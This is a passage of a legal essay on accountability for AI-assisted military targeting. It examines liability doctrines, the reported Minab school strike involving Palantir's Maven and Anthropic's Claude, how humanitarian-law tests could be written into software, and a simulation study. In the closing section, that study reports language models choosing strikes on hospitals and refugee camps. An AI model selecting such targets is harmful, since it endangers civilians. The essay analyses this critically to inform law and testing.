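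Automation bias can support a defence for the officer at the screen, who may have trusted the machine too much but still sincerely believed that the target was military. That belief could be enough for an acquittal at the ICC. Automation bias is much less help to whoever designed the review. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-backed declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce it. A senior officer from one of those countries who allowed twenty seconds per target would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

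### If no human knew

Suppose a hundred civilians die after the operator reasonably trusted the system, the commander saw good test results, and the developers missed a flaw in the training data. Nobody had the mental element of a crime. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* objects that the operator, whom a court might be tempted to blame to close the gap, may have had neither the time nor the information to contest the recommendation.

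Scharf and Bazzy propose closing the gap by treating the system as a "digital subordinate". Superiors must train their subordinates, stop them from committing crimes and punish them if they do. For software, training would mean testing it and correcting its errors, and prevention would mean monitoring it and switching it off when necessary. Scharf and Bazzy accept that nobody can discipline a program, so they would punish the humans responsible for it. A commander could then be guilty under the "should have known" test, which is easier to prove than intent.

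Comparing an AI system to a subordinate is a reasonable guide to good supervision but doubtful as law. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy agree that AI is incapable of intent. The human who accepts a recommendation could commit a crime, but if that person made an honest and reasonable mistake, there is no underlying crime for the commander to answer for.

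Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on Germain Katanga's conviction at the ICC for contributing to an attack that others carried out, and they read the judgment as emphasising contribution over state of mind. A commander who knowingly used a high-risk system could similarly be guilty of contributing to the resulting crimes. They link this type of liability to *dolus eventualis*.

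This reads more into *Katanga* than the judgment supports. The judges rejected *dolus eventualis* as a reading of Article 30. The provision they used to convict Katanga covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians. An air force that uses faulty software to look for enemy fighters has no such purpose. At one point Scharf and Bazzy would also include people who "should have known" that they were helping to bypass legal safeguards. That is a negligence standard, which is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on knowing contributions.

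Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which the prosecution would not have to prove any guilty state of mind. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake had based a version of it on the ICTY's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, whose widest form covers foreseeable crimes by other members of a group. Scharf and Bazzy answer that even this form requires the crimes to have been foreseeable, that the Rome Statute does not mention it, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. Their objections are persuasive, but some also count against their own proposals, which would similarly stretch the Statute to reach people with less guilty states of mind.

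### Developers, states and compensation

The case for holding developers responsible is that they make many of the important decisions, which may include choosing the training data and deciding what the user sees. Scharf and Bazzy would treat them, and the officials who buy the systems, as commanders of a kind. They give the example of a developer who deliberately trains a system on images of one ethnic group because of a prejudiced belief that its members are likely to be terrorists. If that developer knew that an army would use the system to kill civilians, ordinary accessory liability might already be enough to hold the developer responsible.

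Most cases would be less clear. Large teams build these systems, and each member may understand only a part. A developer may finish work on a system years before the war, and does not have effective control over the officers who use it. If a civilian developer did count as a superior, prosecutors would have to meet the stricter test for non-military superiors, which requires at least conscious disregard of clear information. Scharf and Bazzy hope that accessory liability would stop developers from choosing to stay ignorant, but if that liability depends on what developers knew, it would give them another reason not to find out.

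A state can be held responsible without proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Failing to test an AI system properly could be one such violation. Someone would still have to prove the violation, and the state would hold most of the evidence.

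A no-fault compensation scheme would remove that obstacle too. Families would have to show only that a strike killed a civilian, and they could receive money much sooner than through a trial. The state that chose to use the system would pay for its errors. But a state that can pay without explaining what went wrong has less reason to investigate, and might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of its campaign. Compensation would work better alongside a duty to investigate than as a replacement for one.

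### The view that existing law is enough

Trabucco and Larsen see less of a gap. They argue that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel, because people at several levels authorised the target and the law required them to verify it. *Fighting at Machine Speed* likewise concludes that AI has not changed what the law requires, and that only humans can be accountable.

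On this view, a court can examine the commander's choice of tool. A commander who selects a system, accepts its error rate and sets the time for review makes each of these choices with some knowledge of the risk. If all three were reasonable and civilians still died, the deaths were a tragic accident of a kind that happened in wars long before AI, and criminal law does not always hold someone responsible for such deaths.

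This is a good answer to proposals for digital subordinates, but it is weaker for an officer who did not choose the tool. Headquarters may have bought the system, set its thresholds and required its use. *Fighting at Machine Speed* itself warns that if operators cannot change or override a system's output, the system in effect makes the legal judgment, even though a human formally approves the strike. Investigators would then have to look for knowledge higher up, among the people who made the relevant choices.

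Defenders of existing law can also point out that software may leave better evidence than people do. Galić's staff kept no record of the verbal protests they received, whereas a system can record what it displayed and when the officer approved the strike. Scharf and Bazzy describe such records as an objective account of the system's internal operations, but they also warn that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a system worked if it has changed since the strike. Klonowska found that software engineers already adjust AI systems at the front to correct their performance, so the version that recommended a target may no longer exist a month later.

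## Applying the tests to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while children were in class. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) found that the school stands next to a compound belonging to a missile brigade of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and that guided weapons struck the school building directly, along with 12 structures in the compound. Somebody evidently chose the building as a target, and the dispute is about what they thought it was, whereas the judges in the Knin case struggled to work out what the gunners had aimed at.

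Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor reported 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) gives 168 as the total, possibly because someone confused the number of children with the number of dead. The two lowest counts are more credible because they are the most detailed.

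The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran. But no other country in the war fires Tomahawks, and within two weeks a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The Pentagon has not published that inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

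### Where the information stopped

The school building was once part of the base. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* says the wall between them was built by 2016. Torpey's (2026) *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* summarises Bloomberg's investigations of what happened next. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds details from a Los Angeles Times article that seems to reproduce one of Bloomberg's, so the two accounts are not independent.

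| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall goes up between the school and the base | Asser Institute |
| 2018 | A commercial satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Torpey |
| 2019 | An analyst notices changes and records them in a tool with no link to the target database | Torpey |
| 2020 | Congress's audit office criticises long-standing flaws in the database | The Decoder |
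| By February 2026 | Several reviews of the building have left its military classification in place | The Decoder |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit, and some Pentagon personnel know within hours that they were American | Torpey |
| April 2026 | Investigators submit their findings to CENTCOM | KEYT |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. An automated replacement is years late. American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the danger of outdated entries was known long before the Minab strike.

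According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military had relied on seven-year-old images. Those would date from about 2019, a year after the commercial image that already showed a playground. If both dates are right, even the old images may have shown a school, in which case someone either misread them or trusted the label. But "seven years" may be approximate, and the military's image may have been less clear than the commercial one. The image in the target file would show whether the school was visible.

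### What Maven and Claude did

Less than three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the view of former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said a fixed site like the Minab base would normally come from a list that analysts had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. Human reviewers would check it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, so these sources blamed the people who had failed to spot the school or record it.

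In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, listing overreliance on the Maven Smart System as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery. According to Torpey, the Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some CENTCOM personnel relied too heavily on Maven, and some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

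Palantir, which makes Maven, answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality.

These accounts can largely be reconciled. People put the building on the list, and some of those who could have removed it may have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, which would be a form of automation bias. Albergotti's sources were mainly describing normal procedure, whereas the officials in September had worked on the review itself. But a command whose staff failed to check has a motive to blame the software, and Palantir has a motive to blame the data. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level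 clearances at CENTCOM's headquarters, which is another reason to seek documents as well as recollections.

Accounts of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used within Maven, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article carried by Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's figure may be for Maven as a whole. None of these accounts connects Claude to the Minab file, and only the prompts and outputs for that file could show whether Claude summarised anything about the site.

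In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is probably right, but it doesn't establish what the human had looked at.

### The Pentagon's inquiry and the UN's finding

The Pentagon's investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. They submitted findings in April, but an official told CNN that the military needed more time because the failures went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. By then the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA for a review.

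In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (relayed in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). A month after the elections, there was still no news of its release.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". This is the broad meaning of "wilfully" that the ICTY adopted in *Galić*. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. That finding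 means the United States aimed at the building, but it doesn't establish that anyone knew it was a school.

Like the warrants over Ukraine's power grid, this finding rests on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than a conviction requires. The mission also attributed recklessness to a country. According to Torpey, it said that the US was aware of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". A criminal court would have to find recklessness in a person. The analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target, and the analyst's remarks never reached the people who assembled the strike. A prosecutor can't prove a guilty mind by combining what one person knew with what another decided.

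Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission most needed American evidence, but it wrote to the U.S. government three times and got no reply.

### The analyst and the database

When applied to facts about a building, the two tests for superiors, "had reason to know" and "should have known", are only a way of grading knowledge. A person had reason to know if a warning was available to them, and should have known if they had no warning but ought to have looked for information. Either finding may show poor verification without making anyone a war criminal.

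The analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed. How much more the analyst knew depends on the wording of the remarks. The Decoder's headline describes a note "saying one was a school", but the article mentions only changes. A note about a new wall would have given a reader reason to check the site, while a note about a school would have been reason to remove it from the list. The analyst could perhaps have sent the remarks directly to the target database's managers, a feasible precaution unless the rules gave that job to someone else. The original note and the analyst's instructions would show whether the analyst personally failed.

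Auditors criticised the database's flaws in 2020, so its managers had received general warnings, but no published account shows that any of them knew about this school. They should have known that some entries for Iran's naval sites were old, because the DIA had concentrated on other priorities, such as Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. They could have displayed the age of each entry prominently, or suspended entries that nobody had checked for several years. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, also points to the duty to update no-strike lists, which identify places that forces must not attack.

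The managers ordered no attack, so their failures are much better grounds for state responsibility than for a war crimes charge. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached CENTCOM, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The database's edit history and the reports from earlier reviews would show who examined the site, which images they used, and whether anyone rejected a correction.

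### The planners

The planners had a more direct duty to check. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. The New York Times reported that officers are expected to verify old DIA data with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A planner who saw an old date on the record therefore had reason to check it. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a planner with time for a simple search should have known it was there.

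The main argument in the planners' defence is the pace of the campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this left less time for additional confirmations. But the Minab site was a fixed building, and the attackers chose when the war began. If a basic check took ten minutes, a team of twenty could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. Ten minutes is a guess, but even at an hour per target the same team would need about 50 hours.

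CENTCOM's civilian-harm group had shrunk from ten people to one, and fewer than twenty remained across the whole department. One person working through the list at ten minutes per target would need about four working weeks. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. A planner could truthfully say there was no time for a thorough check, but the officials who cut the teams and set the schedule had made one harder.

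After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. CENTCOM also tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The rule against hindsight prevents a court from blaming planners for lacking a tool that did not yet exist. However, manual checks were already possible, and the changes suggest that better automated checks were technically feasible too.

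A planner who honestly believed that the building was still military would probably lack the awareness that the ICC requires. Under *Galić*, the prosecution would have to show that the planner accepted the risk of hitting civilians and that no reasonable person would have relied on the record. The prosecution could probably prove the second point if the record was visibly old and there was time to check. The first is harder to prove, because a planner who assumed that Maven had compared the record with recent images may never have thought about the risk. If CENTCOM had told planners in its training materials that Maven made this comparison, the assumption might even have been reasonable. A court would decide these questions from the training materials, the target file and the log of what each planner opened.

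Boothby also asks why the Iranians put a school beside a military facility. Defenders must do what they feasibly can to keep civilians away from military objectives, but an attacker has to verify the target even if the defender has failed in that duty. If the planners had known about the school, they would still have had to estimate the harm to the children before deciding whether to strike the neighbouring compound during school hours.

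### The officer who approved the target

Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target, and an optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for them.

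Whether anyone vetted the target list could matter more than anything Maven did. If the list was vetted and the commander received a clean result, approving the strike may have been reasonable, and the inquiry would turn to whoever did the vetting. If the commander wrongly assumed that the list had been vetted, that looks like carelessness. A commander who knew that nobody had vetted a list built from old data, and approved the strike anyway, would come much closer to the recklessness the UN mission described.

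That commander could reply that any list of 1,000 targets contains mistakes, and that knowing this in general is different from being aware of a substantial risk to a particular school. This is a good reply if the commander had asked for the usual checks, but much weaker if the commander knew that staff had left them out, because those checks were the ordinary reason to trust the list. Even a commander who knew this might be acquitted at the ICC, having meant to hit a military base. The approval record, the briefing slides and any request for vetting would show whether the commander asked for the checks or knew they had been left out.

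An honest and reasonable mistake by the planners would also rule out their superiors' command responsibility. If the planners were reckless, prosecutors would need evidence that a superior had been warned about their conduct, not just about an outdated database.

Some personnel knew within hours of the strike that the United States had hit the school. From then on, they had concrete evidence that a target record could describe a school as a base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, so they probably hit more than 4,000 of them after the first day. In Strugar's case, the judges treated news of the shelling as notice that called for action. A similar argument here would depend on when the news reached each commander and whether anyone then ordered staff to re-check the remaining targets. Messages from the first night of the war would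 be important evidence about the later strikes, though they could not show what anyone knew before the first one.

### The companies

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Palantir knew the building was a school. The company's statement that its software was not at fault may be true in a narrow sense, since Maven may have worked as designed. It is harder to tell whether Palantir knew that officers were relying on a check that did not exist. If its staff had heard this from users, they had reason to correct the misunderstanding, and a warning on the screen would have been an easy precaution. Even if they had not, one can argue that a company selling software for choosing targets should have asked what its users expected.

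Neither version makes a strong criminal case, because knowing about a misunderstanding doesn't amount to knowing about a crime. The contract, the training courses and the users' support requests would show what the company had promised and what it had been told. For Anthropic, investigators would first need to establish whether Claude had any part in the Minab recommendation.

### Which court could hear the case

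The ICC has no evident route to jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute. The Security Council could refer the case, and Iran Daily has published a call for it to consider doing so, but the United States could veto a referral. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration without joining. Its leaders have a strong reason not to, because a declaration could also open their crackdown on protesters to investigation. The UN mission also found that the crackdown involved crimes against humanity, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

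Even if the ICC had jurisdiction, its prosecutors would have difficulty proving a charge. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so they would probably have to prove that someone intentionally directed an attack against civilians or a civilian object. The Asser Institute notes that gross failures to verify a target could help prove that intent.

American military law offers a more realistic possibility. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), a blog, quotes an analysis by a writer named Orenstein that recommends using Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. The charge is close to the separate offence that O'Sullivan proposes for commanders, and it fits a planner who skipped a required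 check much better than a charge of attacking civilians does. But the American military would have to bring the case against its own personnel. The defence could also argue that target vetting was optional, so the prosecution would need to identify a check that the rules required.

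## Writing the standard down for an AI system

Some users of Maven reportedly expected it to warn them about stale records, while Palantir said that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility. A written standard could have settled before the war whether Maven should give such warnings. The tribunals' tests cannot simply serve as that standard, because they apply to people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli's remark that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". But people can require software to help its users comply with that law, and they can test whether it does.

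### Three things to specify

A standard could govern how people use the system, how the system behaves, or what its maker has to prove before delivery. For old satellite images, the rules might read:

- Use: an officer may not approve a strike on a building until someone has examined an image taken in the last 90 days.
- Behaviour: the system shows the date of the newest image next to each recommendation, and makes no recommendation if that image is more than 90 days old.
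- Proof before delivery: in a test on records with known errors, the system flags at least 90% of the outdated ones, and the maker lists the checks that the system does not perform.

A rule about how people use the system depends on their having time to follow it. The American military already expected its officers to verify old target data before the Minab strike. A rule about how the system itself behaves still works when the staff are exhausted, but it covers only the problems its writers foresaw. A test before delivery can expose a fault before anyone dies, but a system that passed with clean data and rested users may still fail at a busy headquarters.

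Keeping these rules separate also makes it easier to find out who was at fault. If an officer ignored a working warning, investigators would look for a breach of the rule of use, but if the warning never worked, they would examine the maker and the officials who accepted the system.

### Turning the commander's test into requirements

The reasonable commander test covers both how a commander handled information and how they weighed lives against military advantage. The standard for handling information is much easier to write down.

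| What a court would ask about the commander | What a tester could check in the system | What resists translation |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources did the commander consult? | Each recommendation lists its sources and marks those that repeat the same original report | Whether an informant has a motive to lie |
| How old was the information? | The approval screen shows the dates of the newest image and the last human review | How soon this particular building might change its use |
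| What happened to conflicting reports? | Any report that contradicts the recommendation appears beside it | Which report deserves belief |
| How did the commander treat doubt? | The system labels a school or a home as civilian unless it has evidence of current military use | How much evidence is enough |
| Should the commander have looked further? | The system names the missing check and estimates how long it would take | Whether the military situation allows the delay |
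| Should the commander have refused? | The system makes no recommendation when a required check is missing, and explains why | Whether the expected harm is excessive |

Showing contradictory reports is one of the easier requirements, but a system can show a report only if it can find it. The analyst's remarks about Minab were stored in a tool with no link to the target database. The standard therefore has to list the databases that the system must search.

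Any age limit for images also needs evidence to support it, as the 200-metre radius did in Gotovina's case. Suppose 1% of the buildings in a database change use each year. A one-year-old record then has a 1% chance of being out of date, and a seven-year-old record has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99⁷). But in a city where armed groups move into a new building every week, a 90-day limit would be far too long.

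A rule about doubt might require the system to withhold recommendations below a certain confidence score. This works only if the score reflects how often the system is right. A tester can check this by taking 1,000 recommendations scored at 90% and counting how many were right. If the count is close to 900, the score is accurate on average, although it could still be badly wrong for one region or one type of building.

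The duty to look further can also be written as a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a supposed barracks is really a school with 100 people inside, and a check would catch nine out of ten such mistakes. On average, the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 lives. If the building will still be there tomorrow, very little could justify skipping the check. The calculation is less useful when nobody can estimate how many people are inside, and it doesn't show how much harm a delay would cause when the target is about to fire.

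*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), a West Point article about autonomous weapons, names three difficulties for a machine following the laws of war: the rules are of different types, the meanings of their terms vary, and following them requires reasoning about the situation as a whole. A school illustrates all three. A ban on striking anything on the no-strike list requires only a lookup, but a ban on striking schools has an exception when soldiers move in. Judging whether the soldiers have since left may require knowing about a local truce or finding a photograph that nobody filed under the school's name.

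In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose writing legal limits as clauses that software evaluates each time an AI agent acts, using the law in force at that moment. They would also register every agent to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. Their design separates deterministic clauses from those that need interpretation. An age limit of 90 days is deterministic, but a word like "excessive" has to be interpreted. If another AI model does this, somebody has to test that model as well.

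Blycha and colleagues also point out that rules written only by the organisation that deploys an agent may limit what the agent can access without settling what authority it acts under. An army has a more basic version of this problem, because a headquarters that writes its own limits can loosen them just before an offensive. The standard therefore also needs a rule about who may change it.

### What a rule on old images would cost

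An invented example gives an idea of how long checking takes. A list has 1,000 targets, and 20 of them are wrong. A rule that flags old images catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 150 correct targets, so reviewers have 168 entries to check. At 30 minutes each, the checks take 84 hours in total, or a little over four hours for a team of twenty.

| Policy | Hours of review | Wrong targets left, if reviewers never err |
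|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 |
| Review only flagged targets | 84 | 2 |
| Review every target | 500 | 0 |

Finding the first 18 mistakes would take 84 reviewer hours, less than five hours each. Finding the last two would take another 416, because reviewers would have to go through all 832 unflagged entries. In a planned campaign against fixed buildings, it is hard to argue that the first 84 hours are not feasible. The other 416 are more open to argument, but either of the two remaining buildings might be full of children, and the same team could finish the extra work in about 21 hours.

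Reviewers do err, however, and this rule can make them less careful because only 18 of the 168 flags, about 11%, are genuine. Someone who has dismissed eight false flags in a row may not spend the full half-hour on the ninth. If reviewers wrongly clear a third of the genuine flags, six more mistakes get through and eight remain on the list.

The designer could raise the age limit to reduce the false flags. Suppose the higher limit produces 50 false flags but catches only 12 mistakes. The review then takes 31 hours, and again eight mistakes remain, even if the reviewers make no errors. The better limit depends on how careful the reviewers are after several hours of work, which nobody can learn by testing the software alone.

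### A targeting system in twelve modules

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers went further and tried to make the legal tests computable. They presented it in May 2022 at COINE, a workshop on norms and governance in multi-agent systems. The paper describes a hypothetical autonomous system that performs all of a commander's targeting functions, but an army could use some of its parts in a decision-support system.

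| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Extraction of available decisions | Uses intelligence to list the possible attacks, each with a target, a weapon and a method |
| Result prediction | Predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities |
| Evaluation | Scores each result for military advantage and for its effect on civilians |
| Expected evaluation | Combines the scores and probabilities into an average for each attack |
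| Parameters' extraction | Picks out details such as the type of weapon and the timing |
| Treaties fulfilment | Removes attacks that a treaty forbids |
| Goals fulfilment | Removes attacks that achieve too little of what the commander wants |
| Harm minimisation filter | Keeps the attack with the least civilian harm relative to its military advantage |
| Proportionality test | Removes attacks with too much civilian harm relative to their military advantage |
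| Article 57(3) filter | Prefers the less harmful target when two offer a similar advantage |
| Fulfilment of requirements | Keeps only the attacks that passed every test |
| Decisions ordering | Ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage |

Kwik and colleagues use the term "cognitive part" for the modules that predict and score results. They would allow neural networks in these modules, even though people can't easily follow how a network reaches its output. The legal tests would use explicit rules, so anyone reviewing an attack could see which tests it had passed and with what numbers. This is an advantage over using a single opaque model to judge whether a strike is lawful.

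Under the proportionality test, an attack is legal when *IH*/*MA* ≤ *p*, where *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the expected military advantage, and *p* is the ratio above which harm is excessive. The harm minimisation filter then picks the attack with the lowest ratio. The table shows both applied to invented attacks on a headquarters, with *p* set at 2.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Result |
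|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 10 | 30 | 3 | Fails the proportionality test |
| Small bomb by day | 8 | 8 | 1 | Proportionate, but not the lowest ratio |
| Small bomb at night | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Passes both |

So far the system does what the law requires. Suppose the planners then add a night attack on the whole surrounding base, with an advantage of 50 and harm of 10. Its ratio is 0.2, so the filter selects it over the small bomb at night, although the larger attack does five times as much harm. That attack may well be lawful, but a filter for minimising harm should not select it automatically. Because the filter lets only one attack through, the final module also has nothing to rank.

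The Article 57(3) formula has a smaller fault. It selects one target if the advantages are similar and that target involves less harm, and otherwise selects the other. Read literally, it therefore makes a choice even when the advantages are very different and Article 57(3) doesn't apply. A programmer could easily fix this, and one benefit of writing the law as formulas is that such mistakes become visible.

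A more serious gap is that none of the twelve modules determines whether the target is military. Kwik and colleagues place that question in an earlier stage, when intelligence staff analyse targets, and they accept that telling combatants from civilians may still be very difficult for a machine. If the database had described the Minab school as a naval building with no civilians in it, the expected harm and the ratio would both have been close to zero, and the strike could have passed the tests for civilian harm.

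The scores are the other weak point. Kwik and colleagues suggest that human annotators score each possible result for each value at stake, such as civilian life or military advantage, and that a model be trained to predict these scores. Given how widely the experts in *Unreliable Protection* disagreed, the choice of annotators could decide the outcome. Suppose the expected harm of a strike is 15, and one team scores its military advantage at 10 while another scores it at 5. The ratios are then 1.5 and 3. Kwik and colleagues do not propose a figure for *p*, but if it were 2, a system trained on the first team's scores would classify the strike as legal, and one trained on the second team's would classify it as illegal.

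Kwik and colleagues would verify such a system by measuring the accuracy of the cognitive part statistically, in the setting where an army intends to use it, and checking the legal rules formally. A follow-up paper from that December, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents a formal model and an experimental verification. Such work can show that the rules run as written, but not that *p* is right.

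### Can a number settle proportionality?

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that AI decision-support systems may reduce proportionality assessments to "mere numerical computations" and sideline the judgement, ethical deliberation and legal reasoning that the law requires. She sees this as the latest step in a longer trend towards quantifying war.

Several reasons support her view. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so there is no fixed rate for weighing one against the other. The advantage also depends on the rest of the campaign. Destroying a bridge, for example, gains more on the day before the enemy needs to cross it. A trained model rates an attack by its resemblance to earlier cases and may miss the one fact that makes this case different. Numbers also influence the people who read them. An officer who sees "expected civilian deaths 12,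 limit 30" may feel that another 18 deaths would be acceptable.

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), a fuller version of the framework, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers accept that the assessment is qualitative. All commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, they write, but reasonable commanders might disagree about bombing a hotel or a museum where the enemy's high command is meeting. They argue that the law requires only that the balance not be unreasonable, and that a commander probably could not state the exact weight given to each injured waiter or dead adjutant either. They conclude that a computer could still calculate the estimates, and they leave the commander responsible for the attack.

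This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a machine to explain its decisions better than a person can. But a commander who can't state the weights can still answer questions about the decision, and another commander will weigh things differently. Software applies the same weights in every strike, so one wrong weight can affect a whole campaign.

Defenders of quantification can also point out that armed forces have used numbers for years. The American "non-combatant casualty value" set the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. Drinkall, relying on research by Gregory McNeal, gives a value of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Strikes expected to exceed it needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the value for urban strikes was reportedly 35. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by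 2018.

These thresholds determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck would have been below the Iraq threshold but still clearly disproportionate, while a strike expected to kill 31 might have been lawful. The precedent therefore supports using a number to decide when a more senior person must review a strike, but not using *p* as a legal limit.

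Some useful requirements need no exchange rate between lives and advantage at all:

- The system never recommends an attack if another available attack offers at least the same advantage with less expected harm.
- Adding civilians to a scenario never makes the system more favourable to the strike.
- Swapping the nationalities of the attackers and the victims doesn't change the legal assessment.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, uses the last of these. In one scenario, Saudi Arabia drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Yemeni civilians die. A second version makes Yemen the attacker. Both answers began by calling the attack a severe violation of the law and a likely war crime, but the answer with Yemen as the attacker then questioned a premise of the scenario by discussing which factions make up Yemen's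 armed forces. Those divisions are reasonable to mention, so one pair proves little. A tester would need many pairs, preferably including some with invented countries.

A system could pass all of these checks and still be far too willing to kill civilians, as long as it was equally willing in every case. The checks can detect inconsistency and needless deaths, but people still have to decide how much harm is too much.

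### Testing language models against the law of war

Drinkall tested what language models do when they have to choose targets themselves. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, in an air crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to missile strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

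The study counted strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and on "dual-use" targets, such as power stations and railways, which may be lawful to strike. Drinkall also assigned each type of target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real incidents. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The study measured the average expected deaths for each model's strikes on these targets, and the highest figure in each simulation.

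| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose more harmful targets as the crisis went on. The number of civilian strikes varied little by region and more by model, although only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear.

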